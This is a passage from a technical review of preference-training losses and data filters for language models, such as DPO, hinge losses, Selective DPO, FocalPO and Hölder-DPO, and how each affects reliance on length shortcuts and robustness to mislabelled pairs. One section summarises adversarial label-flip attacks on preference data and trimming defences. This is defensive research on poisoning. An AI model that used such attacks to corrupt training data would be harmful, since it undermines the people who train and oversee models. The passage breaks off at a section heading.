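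The two teams' data may explain the disagreement. InternLM2's developers had far more pairs than the Skywork team, which cut its collection from 378,000 to about 80,000. Part of that filtering did by hand what a stopping loss does automatically. In one safety dataset, the Skywork team kept only the adversarial pairs because an early version of its reward model already ranked the others correctly almost every time. The team also included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset in which the rejected response looks polished but contains an error. A stopping loss has less to correct when the data contains fewer redundant easy pairs and more pairs that oppose superficial shortcuts.

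The labels are another possible reason. ArmoRM, another reward model, labeled about 73% of the Skywork pairs. It scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. If ArmoRM favors some style, the labels will reflect that bias even in the hardest pairs, and concentrating on those pairs will not remove it.

The logistic loss does less well in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025), which trains a reward model on a language model's internal activations to pick the best of several attempts at a reasoning problem. With other settings unchanged, the hinge loss and a pairwise logistic loss sometimes beat the standard choice, a logistic loss on single attempts. The hinge loss is also applied to single attempts, as max(0, 1 − yR), where R is the predicted reward and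 y marks the attempt as correct or incorrect. It stops training on an attempt once the reward is at least 1 on the correct side of zero, whether or not a competing attempt at the same problem scores higher. The labels are also more objective than preferences about chat answers, so there is less reason to expect a length shortcut.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in how much a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the preference label in 58% of test pairs and opposes it in the rest. If a new loss lowers accuracy on the agreeing pairs from 80% to 70% but raises it on the opposing pairs from 40% to 54%, overall accuracy stays at 63%, although the model now relies much less on the shortcut. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee a better language model. In summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a DPO or SLiC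 model ranked pairs and how often its summaries won.

### Training only on low-confidence pairs

Removing the separated pairs from the data imitates a stopping loss without changing the loss function. Singhal and colleagues tried this on their three datasets. They trained a new reward model on only the pairs where the original model's average margin showed low confidence, which were roughly half of the data. They then used each reward model in reinforcement learning. The last column shows how often simulated annotators preferred the resulting language model to the one trained with the standard reward model.

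| Dataset | Reward model accuracy (%) | Correlation of reward with length | Average answer length (tokens) | Preferred to standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5 → 58.8 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 230 → 141 | 44 |
| Stack | 70 → 59.5 | 0.55 → 0.31 | 257 → 244 | 44 |
| RLCD | 80 → 77.2 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 94 → 97 | 50 |

The correlation with length fell on all three datasets, as expected from the argument for stopping. But accuracy also fell, and both drops were largest on Stack. The correlation may therefore have fallen because the reward models learned less overall. Singhal and colleagues did not train on a random half of the data, so their results don't show how much of the change came from having fewer pairs.

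The results after reinforcement learning are no more encouraging. On WebGPT, answers became much shorter but scored worse with the simulated annotators. On RLCD, they became slightly longer even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may favour long answers, so the 44% score on WebGPT could partly reflect the shorter answers. Length explains the Stack result less well, since answers there were only 5% shorter.

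It is also unclear how closely the selection resembles a stopping loss. The paper describes the selected pairs as "low-confidence", but no pair can satisfy the printed rule, which requires a confidence below one threshold and above a second, higher one. If the researchers kept pairs with confidence near zero, they discarded both the separated pairs and the confidently misranked ones. A stopping loss would have kept the misranked pairs, most of which opposed the shortcut.

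Singhal and colleagues also retrained the model on RLCD after removing only the pairs with the highest margins. The margins of the remaining pairs clustered more tightly around zero and varied less during training, as they had on WebGPT, the dataset where the reliance on length was strongest. They took this as a sign that removing the easy pairs had made the problem worse. Training on the easy pairs had apparently helped the model learn the rest.

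Adding easy pairs worked better than removing them. Singhal and colleagues added a quarter more data by relabelling a prompt's rejected response as chosen and pairing it with a response to a different prompt. The model separated these pairs with high confidence because one response was off topic. The correlation with length fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy on any of them. In the original data, chosen responses are longer on average, so length slightly favours the wrong answer in the added pairs. An easy pair is therefore harmful only if the shortcut makes it easy. The benefit only partly carried over to the language models, whose answers were shorter than with the standard reward model on WebGPT, about as long on Stack and longer on RLCD.

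### Keeping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, report better results from stricter selection. They calculate each pair's DPO margin with a Llama-3 model that has already had preference training, and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They then train a different model on that subset. Selective DPO instead keeps the easier pairs.

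They reason that pairs with a margin near zero are borderline cases with large gradients. But they rank pairs by the signed margin, so the selection starts with the most badly misranked pairs and reaches the borderline cases only if fewer than 10% of pairs are misranked. If the Llama-3 model misranks 20–30% of pairs, as a reward model did on other popular datasets, the subset consists almost entirely of misranked pairs. Training on this subset would then be a more extreme version of what a stopping loss does late in training, when most pairs are above the threshold.

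Qi and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The most relevant category is Chat-Hard, which includes pairs where the worse response is superficially more appealing. The table shows results for Chat-Hard and the reasoning category. Each cell gives accuracy after training on the selected 10%, a random 10% and the full dataset.

| Training data | Chat-Hard (%) | Reasoning (%) |
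|---|---|---|
| SHP | 63.4 / 51.6 / 60.4 | 55.3 / 55.9 / 56.2 |
| Skywork | 77.9 / 64.3 / 68.9 | 61.4 / 63.4 / 83.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.3 / 59.8 / 60.3 | 69.0 / 68.9 / 70.6 |
| RLHFlow | 71.0 / 69.4 / 71.3 | 69.9 / 75.6 / 77.2 |

Reward models trained on the selected pairs scored higher on Chat-Hard than those trained on a random sample for all four datasets, and higher than those trained on the full data for three. This is some of the best evidence that concentrating on unseparated pairs can make a reward model less vulnerable to superficial appeal. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how much of SHP they kept. Accuracy on Chat-Hard peaked at 64.5% with the hardest 15% of pairs, then fell steadily as they added easier ones, to 60.4% with all of them.

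On reasoning, the selected pairs did worse than the full data on every dataset, and worse than a random 10% on two of them, by 2 and 6 points. On Skywork, they scored 22 points below the full data. Most of that drop comes from using less data, because the random sample also scored 20 points lower. A stopping loss would avoid at least that part of the drop, because it lets the model learn from each pair until the pair is separated.

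The data on length are limited. Responses in the subset selected from Skywork were about 7% longer than in the full dataset. Rejected responses were on average 13.6% longer than chosen ones in the full dataset and 14.0% longer in the subset, so the selection favoured long responses without noticeably widening the relative length gap between rejected and chosen ones. When Qi and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the longest responses, overall accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 75.9% for their own selection and 71.9% for a random one. Long responses therefore explain at most part of the benefit.

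They also trained a language model with DPO on each subset and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2. Compared with a random 10%, the selected pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by about one point on every dataset. The gap between the raw and controlled rates barely changed on three datasets. On UltraFeedback, the raw rate went from level with the controlled rate to 1.1 points above it, which hints at longer answers. Nothing in these figures suggests that training on hard pairs made answers shorter.

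### The argument that fading leaves a shortcut dormant

The case for stopping assumes that further updates on a separated pair strengthen the shortcut. In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) argue almost the reverse, that a fading loss weakens too early. In their view, the logistic weight shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly, and the model can keep a "latent sensitivity" to the shortcut that reappears on unfamiliar inputs. They argue that a better loss would keep updating the model until the margin is comfortably wide.

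Their loss adds a squared hinge to the logistic loss. The resulting pair weight is

λσ(−m) + 2(1 − λ)·max(0, δ − m),

where m is the difference in average log probability per token, scaled by β, δ is the required margin and λ balances the two parts. With λ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a pair has a weight of 1.25 at m = 0, 0.69 at m = 0.5 and 0.13 at m = 1. The added term pushes hard on pairs that are only just separated, but it is itself a stopping loss, and above δ only the logistic part remains.

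The disagreement comes mainly from differences in the data. Feng and colleagues built 15,388 pairs in which the chosen response is careful reasoning by GPT-4o and the rejected response is a rewrite that openly relies on a shortcut, such as assuming that a doctor must be a man. The shortcut favors the rejected response in every pair, so continuing to push the two responses apart always weakens the shortcut. In ordinary preference data, the shortcut may favor the chosen response in most of the widely separated pairs, and the same push would strengthen it. Both arguments can be right about their own data, and both support giving more weight to pairs where the shortcut is wrong.

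The experiments only partly support the claim that fading is the cause. One test used HANS, a set of sentence pairs where shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows from the other. Feng and colleagues report that Llama-2-13B, after training on the new pairs, reached 95.9% accuracy with their method and 57.9% with DPO. But it reached 85.7% with CPO, which also uses the fading logistic loss. A second model reached 99.6% with their method, 51.2% with DPO and 96.9% with CPO. Most of DPO's failure must therefore have another cause, such as its reference model or its lack of a supervised term.

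An ablation estimates the effect of the squared hinge more directly. Removing it raised the bias score from 6.99 to 8.14, where lower is better. Removing the logistic part raised the score to 10.38, and removing the information from the shortcut-based rejected responses raised it to 9.82. The squared hinge helped, but the choice of rejected responses mattered more. The IPO scores in the comparison are not evidence about the squared loss, because Feng and colleagues cite a different method from 2025 with the same abbreviation.

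### Supervised training, DPO and KTO on planted shortcuts

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the training pairs, so they knew which features were spurious. In the affected pairs of one mathematics dataset, for example, the correct solution contained particular common words and the rejected one did not. In the affected pairs of a question-answering dataset, the chosen answer was always "no answer". They trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

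DPO was the most stable. Its average accuracy changed by at most 3 percentage points between the two levels on each of the nine datasets. On the "no answer" data, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 10.8% with supervised fine-tuning, from 30.7% to 20.0% with KTO, and from 30.9% to 28.4% with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning still had the highest accuracy on most of the question-answering datasets, while DPO and KTO were much better at mathematics.

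These results do not isolate the shape of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning has no rejected response and no margin, so it has no pair weight to compare. KTO's weight fades on both sides of zero, but KTO also scores each response separately. The study did not include a hinge or squared loss.

The training settings also differed. Supervised fine-tuning ran for three epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO ran for one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and KTO for one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁶. DPO may have resisted the shortcuts, or it may have changed the models too little for them to learn the shortcuts. Shuieh and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy before training, which would help distinguish these explanations. A proper test could use the same datasets with planted shortcuts. It would apply the logistic and hinge losses to the same DPO margin, match the trained models for distance from the reference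 model, and record how many pairs crossed the hinge threshold.

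## Losses and filters that ignore misranked pairs

Stopping losses take weight away from pairs that the model already ranks well. Several preference-training methods instead discard or downweight the pairs that the model gets wrong, because those pairs may be mislabelled or too hard to learn from. The danger is that many of these pairs may also oppose a shortcut. When the reward models of Singhal and colleagues confidently misranked a pair, the rejected response was usually longer.

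Discarding misranked pairs can make a shortcut more predictive than it was in the original labels. Suppose that 60 of every 100 pairs agree with the length shortcut, and that a model that relies partly on length correctly ranks 80% of the agreeing pairs and 40% of the opposing ones. Discarding every misranked pair leaves 48 agreeing pairs and 16 opposing ones. The rule "longer is better" then fits 75% of the data instead of 60%, and the best margin for a model that detects only which response is longer rises from 0.41 to 1.10.

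### Selective DPO

Selective DPO, from Gao and colleagues, is the strictest of these filters. It ranks pairs by validation loss, which is their average DPO loss under models that did not train on them. It then trains a fresh model on only the pairs with the lowest loss, from easiest to hardest. For UltraFeedback, it uses the easiest half.

A model misranks a pair when its loss on that pair is above 0.69. If the models misrank 20–30% of pairs, the discarded half contains nearly all of the misranked pairs, plus many that the models rank correctly by a narrow margin.

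With the same training recipe, models trained on only the easy pairs beat models trained on all pairs, across four base models and two datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit comes from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after training on UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the raw win rate, the length-controlled win rate and the difference between them. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, which takes fewer computing resources.

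| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 / 15.1 (−2.6) | 15.5 / 18.2 (−2.7) |
| SimPO | 20.8 / 21.5 (−0.7) | 20.3 / 22.0 (−1.7) |
| Selective DPO with LoRA | 27.4 / 25.4 (+2.0) | 18.3 / 21.1 (−2.8) |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 / 27.1 (+1.8) | 25.3 / 24.9 (+0.4) |

The length-controlled rate on Mistral-7B rose by 12 points, so longer answers can't explain the whole gain. But the raw rate went from 2.6 points below the controlled rate to 1.8 points above it, which suggests that answers did get longer. Gao and colleagues list as a limitation that Selective DPO "tends to favor longer responses due to potential data bias". The LoRA run on Llama-3 used the same kind of filter, but the difference between its two rates is almost the same as for DPO.

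Some of the gain over DPO may come from tuning. The DPO figures in the table come from the SimPO benchmark. In the FocalPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with ordinary DPO on a version of UltraFeedback and got 18.6% and 20.6%, about six points higher than the table's figures on both measures.

The filter could lengthen answers in at least two ways. It may have removed too many of the pairs in which the shorter response wins. Alternatively, the remaining pairs may be so consistent that they push the model further from the reference model, and DPO models already tend to extrapolate to lengths beyond their training data. The second explanation fits the finding that Selective DPO produced wider margins on test pairs than DPO did.

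The evidence for the first explanation is weak. The length difference between chosen and rejected responses showed no significant trend from easy pairs to difficult ones. In some of the hardest pairs, including the ferry-trip pair, the chosen response was the long one. In another, the user asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a passage about applying for them. The rejected response is "Yes." and the chosen one is an excited paragraph about passports. Dropping pairs like these should make answers shorter. However, these examples come from the Argilla data, while the win rates in the table come from models trained on UltraFeedback.

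The filter also discards useful pairs. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 14.5% after Selective DPO and 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Keeping the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues blame the low score on the loss of mathematical pairs, which tend to be hard, and on a conversational style that broke the required answer format. The other three models also scored lower after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO, by 0.8 to 6.1 points.

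### Testing whether hard pairs are errors

Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and training on those pairs still did harm. It is therefore unlikely that nearly all of the original labels were wrong, but many could have been. If half were wrong, reversing all of them would leave the error rate unchanged, because it would correct one half and corrupt the other.

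In a more selective test on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM identified as wrong, then trained with ordinary DPO. Both win rates rose by less than one point on both models. This is better evidence that mislabelling is not the main cause, provided ArmoRM can recognise wrong labels. If ArmoRM favours the same style as the annotators, it would miss the errors caused by that preference, and they might have reversed correct labels on pairs where the better response lacks that style.

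They also checked whether the model was forgetting the easy pairs as it moved on to hard ones. Neither mixing random pairs into every batch nor changing the learning rate prevented the decline. None of these tests distinguishes pairs that are hard because they oppose a shortcut from pairs that are hard for any model of that size.

### FocalPO

FocalPO slightly reduces the weight of misranked pairs instead of removing the pairs. Liu and colleagues designed it in response to a finding by Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) that DPO seldom corrects the pairs a model misranks, even though it gives those pairs the largest weights. If DPO can't correct these pairs, the weight it gives them may be wasted.

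On the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B, the raw win rate rose from 47.5% under DPO to 49.8% under FocalPO, and the length-controlled rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7%. The length-controlled rate rose by 6.5 points and the raw rate by only 2.3, which does not suggest that FocalPO made the answers longer and may mean it made them shorter. On Mistral-7B, the raw rate rose from 18.6% to 20.1% and the length-controlled rate from 20.6% to 22.5%, so the gap between them barely changed.

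Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite emphasis, using ordinary focal loss with an exponent of 1, and it did worse than DPO. This loss is close to a stopping loss, because it gives a pair at m = 3 only about a tenth of its logistic weight, and few DPO experiments have used anything like it. The result is evidence against stopping, at least as a way to improve win rates.

The comparison is uneven, though. A pair at m = −2 has 3.3 times the weight of a pair at m = 1 under DPO, 2.7 times under FocalPO and 7.5 times under this focal loss, so the focal loss departs much further from DPO than FocalPO does. The focal loss run also used the same learning rate as FocalPO, which may not have suited the focal loss.

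### Why Selective DPO and FocalPO differ

The most obvious difference is that Selective DPO gives half of the pairs no weight at any point in training, while FocalPO changes the relative weights only a little.

A change this small is unlikely to protect a shortcut much, and it is hard to see how it could raise a win rate by six points. Liu and colleagues searched four learning rates for each method on Llama-3 and reported the best result. This gave DPO a fair chance, but some of the difference could be due to luck in the search.

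Selective DPO also acts earlier than FocalPO. It chooses its pairs before the final model starts training, so a discarded pair never returns. FocalPO keeps all pairs in training and weights them by the current margin, so the model may still correct a shortcut it learned early.

Differences in the training data are a less likely explanation. FocalPO's Llama-3 pairs are the model's own responses ranked by ArmoRM, while UltraFeedback contains responses from several models, rated by GPT-4. But both methods were also used to train the same Mistral model on UltraFeedback. In that setting, Selective DPO raised the raw rate by 4.4 points relative to the controlled rate, while FocalPO lowered it by 0.4.

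### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

The best reason to ignore grossly misranked pairs is that some labels are wrong. Statisticians measure the harm from bad data with an influence function. If θ*(ε) denotes the parameters that training reaches when a share ε of the labels are flipped, the influence is the size of the derivative

∂θ*(ε)/∂ε at ε = 0.

A loss is redescending if the influence of a flipped pair falls to zero as the model's margin against its label grows. DPO lacks this property because its pair weight approaches 1 for badly misranked pairs. Conservative DPO, robust DPO and IPO also lack it.

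*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* derives Hölder-DPO to have the redescending property. With p = σ(m), its training loss for one pair is

f(m) = −(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ),

and differentiating gives the pair weight

γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)².

At the default of γ = 2, the weight is 6p²(1 − p)², which is symmetric around m = 0. It is 0.375 at m = 0 and 0.066 at both m = −2 and m = 2. Hölder-DPO therefore gives well-separated pairs as little weight as badly misranked ones, and trains mostly on pairs with m near zero.

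This symmetry offers some protection against shortcuts. In Case 1 of the two-feature example, where quality determines every label and length agrees with 80% of them, the opposing pairs fall only to a margin of about −0.46 under this loss. At that margin they keep 90% of their starting weight, while the agreeing pairs lose most of theirs as they separate, so the opposing pairs can pull the length weight back down. If the length gaps are twice as large, the opposing pairs fall to about −2 and keep less than a fifth of their weight. The correction is then much slower, and a short training run might end before it happens.

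The theory assumes that flipped pairs have almost no likelihood under the true model. This isn't so for a correctly labelled pair that opposes the shortcut, because the true model would rank it correctly. But during training the loss depends on the current model's margins, which a shortcut can distort.

The experiments tested random label flips. With 40% of labels flipped in a multilingual dialogue dataset, an 8-billion-parameter model had a GPT-4 win rate of 63.1% after training with Hölder-DPO and 58.0% after DPO. Hölder-DPO can also be used to estimate the fraction of labels that are wrong, by fitting an extra scale factor that shrinks when part of the data doesn't fit the model. For Anthropic's dialogues with their original labels, the estimate was about 25%.

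Removing the suspect pairs from those dialogues raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method tested, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. Many of the removed pairs contained two responses that both supplied information the model should have refused to give, and an annotator's choice between two such responses may well be arbitrary. However, the 25% estimate is based only on the model's disagreement with the labels, and a model that relied on length would also disagree with correct labels.

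### Trimming and token weights

Two methods from 2026 avoid using the sign of a pair's margin to decide what to trust. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which labels to flip. They assume that the model's log probabilities are linear in fixed features, apart from a normalising constant. Let v be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The pair's gradient is −βσ(−m)v, and after a flip it is βσ(m)v. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, the flip changes the gradient by exactly

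βσ(m)v + βσ(−m)v = βv.

The damage from a flip therefore depends only on the size of v, which a developer can compute before training without knowing which labels are correct. The method removes the K pairs with the largest v, and a softer version only reduces their weights. This introduces some error, because most of the removed pairs may be clean, but it limits the damage from the remaining flips.

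In a test on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, an attack flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest v. The KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels fell from 0.155 to 0.018 with trimming and to 0.064 with the softer version. This is the most favourable case, because the attacker and the defender rank pairs by the same score. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, trimming reduced the divergence only from 0.130 to 0.118 when both models had the same added penalty.

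Trimming does not inherently preserve a shortcut. If length is one of the features, a large length difference increases v whichever response won, so the filter can remove pairs that favour the longer response as well as pairs that favour the shorter one. But the defence aims to match ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, so if that model relies on length, a model trained with a perfect defence will too.

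Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, weight individual tokens instead of whole pairs. They rank the probabilities of all tokens in a batch, then compare the ranks of the tokens at the same position in the two responses. With ranks F between 0 and 1, the weight of a position is

1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F_rejected − F_chosen)).

A position gets less weight if the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected token than to the chosen one. The weights range from 1.11 to 2.02, so every position still affects the loss. When 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogues were flipped at random, 53% of responses were safe under this method, compared with 38% under DPO.

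Their theory suggests that downweighting suspicious pairs too early is harmful. When labels flip at a uniform rate ε, their condition for downweighting to help is that ε exceeds the average of σ(−m). That average is 0.5 at the start of DPO, so the condition fails for any flip rate below one half. They argue that downweighting at that stage removes more correct signal than noise. The condition can hold later, once the model has separated most of the clean pairs.

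Zhu and colleagues also followed 128 pairs through 30 training steps. Under DPO, the loss fell at about the same rate for pairs that the initial model separated well as for the others. Under their method, it fell much faster for the well-separated pairs. A reward model agreed with the labels on 83% of the well-separated pairs and 59% of the others, so the well-separated pairs were probably more reliable on average. But a pair can appear reliable under both models because the models share a shortcut, and concentrating on such pairs would then strengthen that shortcut.

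### A test with length-dependent labels

Most of these experiments flip labels at random and measure average reward, win rate or safety, which don't show whether a model has come to rely more on length. The exception is *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026), in which labels in Anthropic's dialogues were flipped according to response length, so that the data favoured shorter responses. Cho, Kim and Kim trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this data and measured how accurately it ranked test pairs.

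One of the methods they compared was Dr. DPO, which minimises −β′ times the logarithm of the average of p^(1/β′). Differentiating this shows that a pair's weight is proportional to

p^(1/β′) · (1 − p).

Dr. DPO therefore gives badly misranked pairs very little weight. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* classifies it as lacking the redescending property, but by this formula the weight falls to zero as p approaches zero.

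Dr. DPO became less accurate than ordinary DPO once 20% or more of the labels were flipped based on length, as one would expect if ignoring misranked pairs preserves a shortcut. In these dialogues, the chosen response is originally longer in about 58% of pairs. If the flip rate counts all pairs, the shorter response is chosen in about 62% after 20% are flipped. Brevity is then the shortcut, but the longer response is chosen in many correctly labelled pairs. A model that has started to favour brevity misranks those pairs, and Dr. DPO reduces their weight.

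GAPO, the new method from Cho and colleagues, stayed the most accurate, and its accuracy declined smoothly. It shifts the model slightly in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins drop the most. A pair's margin tends to drop more if its gradient is large and points the same way as the batch average, so a negative margin does not by itself lower a pair's weight. If most of a batch favours a shortcut, this rule might reduce the weight of the pairs that agree with the shortcut, though the experiment did not check that.

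The result was different when 20% of UltraFeedback labels were flipped at random. A Mistral-7B model then had raw and length-controlled win rates of 23.3% and 27.4% under Dr. DPO, 24.6% and 25.1% under SimPO, and 29.9% and 27.8% under GAPO. Dr. DPO's raw rate was the furthest below its controlled rate, so it shows no sign of longer answers. GAPO's raw rate was above its controlled rate, which is a sign of longer answers. SimPO and Dr. DPO define the margin differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pair weights. But like FocalPO's results, it suggests that reducing the weight of misranked pairs does not always make answers longer.

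### One margin, two kinds of pair

A mislabelled pair can have the same negative margin as a correctly labelled pair in which the shortcut favours the rejected response. A loss that depends only on the margin gives both pairs the same weight. Training on both corrects the shortcut but also teaches the model the labelling error, and discarding both to avoid that error leaves the shortcut in place.

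Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how little a single label can reveal even without a shortcut. They give each pair a reliability w between 0 and 1 and write the probability of the observed label as

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

A pair with w = 1 trains as in DPO, one with w = ½ has no effect, and one with w = 0 trains as if its label were reversed. The method keeps w at 1 unless the model's ranking clearly contradicts the label.

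Now suppose that the true margin d is known, and that a pair's label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The best possible guess about which it is will still be wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|),

which is 27% at |d| = 1 and 5% at |d| = 3. Identifying every reversed label among n pairs requires margins of about log n, or roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs. In real training the true margin is unknown, so the model's own estimate has to stand in for it. Their guarantee accordingly requires an initial DPO fit that points in roughly the right direction. Flips that depend on a feature of the responses can break this condition.

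In their simulation closest to annotators who follow a shortcut, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. The weights learned by DPO pointed about 34° away from the true direction. The new reweighting method reduced this only to 32°, and no other method did better, while training on the correct labels gave 9°. The new method did much better when errors occurred at random on clear-cut pairs, flagging 95% of the flipped labels and under 1% of the correct ones.

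Results on a language model fall between these extremes. Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and flipped 10% to 30% of the labels at random. Against DPO trained on the original labels, their method won 53% to 55% of comparisons at every flip rate, while ordinary DPO fell from 46% to 35% as the flip rate rose. Only 24% to 50% of the pairs their method downweighted had flipped labels. The others could be original labelling errors, near ties or correctly labelled pairs that oppose a shortcut. A reward model judged the comparisons, and if it favoured the same shortcut, the win rate would not show the harm from downweighting those correctly labelled pairs.

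Waiting before discarding any pairs might ease the conflict. In Case 2 of the two-feature example, ignoring misranked pairs was harmful only because it began before the model had learned to rank the opposing pairs. The flags of Luo and colleagues also became more accurate with training. After the first epoch, 17% to 42% of flagged pairs had flipped labels, and after the second, 24% to 50% did. But the wait cannot be too long, because a model that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise the wrong labels. Those pairs then have positive margins, so a filter for misranked pairs misses them.

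## Weights keyed to length, and ties that isolate it

A loss that depends only on the margin weights a pair the same whether the model separated its responses by length or by quality. Some methods avoid this by adjusting the loss for the number of tokens in each response. Others add training pairs whose responses differ only in the shortcut.

### How length enters the DPO margin

A language model writes one token at a time, so the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, break the DPO margin down in the same way:

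m = β(sum of q over the chosen response − sum of q over the rejected response),

where q is a token's log probability under the model minus its log probability under the reference.

Every token counts equally in the margin, so a longer response has more influence on it. Suppose the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, β is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.05. The margin is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 1, and the logistic weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.27. A hinge loss with its threshold at 1 would stop training on the pair, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the shorter response were the chosen one, the same change would produce a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.73. Both effects reverse if training lowers the log probabilities.

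Length also affects the direction of the update, because the gradient has one term per token. In this pair, training raises the probability of the chosen response's 300 tokens, the last of which marks the end of the response. It also lowers the probability of the rejected response's end marker at position 100. The model therefore learns to stop later, or earlier if the labels are swapped.

### Normalising and discounting tokens

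SimPO divides each response's log probability by its length, so each token has a weight of 1/|y| instead of 1. Raising every token's log probability by the same amount now raises both averages equally and leaves the margin unchanged. The weighting also changes the gradient's direction, because each token of a 100-token response has three times the weight of each token of a 300-token one. But SimPO doesn't change how often the preferred answer is the longer one, so the model can still learn to prefer whatever distinguishes long answers from short ones.

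*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes LD-DPO, which multiplies the log probabilities of the longer response's extra tokens (those past the length of the shorter response) by a factor κ between 0 and 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. At κ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and at κ = 0 it ignores the extra tokens. At κ = 0.5, the 300-token response in the example counts as 200 tokens, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.5.

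Their theoretical argument for the method is weaker than the method itself. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find sensitivities inversely proportional to those probabilities. Longer responses have lower probabilities, so they conclude that DPO gives more weight to the longer response. By that reasoning, if every token has a log probability of −1, a 200-token response would matter e⁵⁰ times as much as a 150-token one. But training changes the probabilities only through the model's parameters. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the probabilities cancel, and both responses enter the DPO gradient with the same factor, βσ(−m). The remaining effect of length comes from the number of tokens.

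In tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answers got much shorter as κ fell from 1 to 0.5 and only slightly shorter below that. Quality peaked at κ = 0.5, which fits the view that some of the content in the extra tokens is worth learning. In an ablation, discounting the extra tokens only in chosen responses cut the average AlpacaEval 2 answer from 393 tokens to 352, and discounting them only in rejected responses cut it to 351. The second result is harder to explain. Pairs with a long rejected response should teach the model to write less, so one might expect discounting the extra tokens to lengthen answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that on such pairs DPO suppresses the long response without making the short one more likely.

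### Length-regularised DPO

Park and colleagues instead make length an explicit cost. They start from the RLHF objective and subtract α for every token in the response:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − α|y|, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference.

The exact solution has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with r − α|y| in place of r:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x).

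Solving for the score that explains the annotators' choices gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x).

Z(x) cancels between the two responses, and the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(m + α(|y_c| − |y_r|)).

The equation in the paper has a plus sign, although this may seem to turn the penalty on length into a bonus. The formula attributes α|y| of the annotators' preference to length in advance, which leaves less for the model to learn. A minus sign would require wider margins on pairs with longer chosen responses and would encourage long answers.

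The added term does not depend on the model's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient of the margin. The direction of a pair's update is the same as in DPO, and only the pair weight changes:

σ(−m − α(|y_c| − |y_r|)).

A pair with a longer chosen response counts as partly separated before training starts. With α = 0.01, one of the values used for Anthropic's dialogues, and a length difference of 100 tokens, a pair at m = 0 has a weight of 0.27 if the longer response was chosen and 0.73 if the shorter one was, versus 0.50 for both in DPO. At m = 2, the weights are 0.05 and 0.27. The average length difference in these dialogues is only about four tokens, so the method acts mainly through pairs with large differences.

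Changing only the example weights can still change where training ends. When the labels are noisy enough for the loss to have a minimum, the best value of m + α(|y_c| − |y_r|) is the margin that ordinary DPO would have reached. If the model can represent length as a separate feature, its weight on length therefore falls by exactly α and its other weights stay the same. In Case 3 of the two-feature example, where annotators favoured length, the logistic loss ended with weights of 1.27 on quality and 0.84 on length. An α of 0.84 would remove the length weight, an α of 0.5 would leave 0.34, and an α of 1.2 would make the model prefer short answers. Choosing α well requires knowing how strong the bias is. If the model can fit every label, as in Case 1, the margins grow without limit and the fixed offset gradually stops mattering.

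### Results with the length penalty

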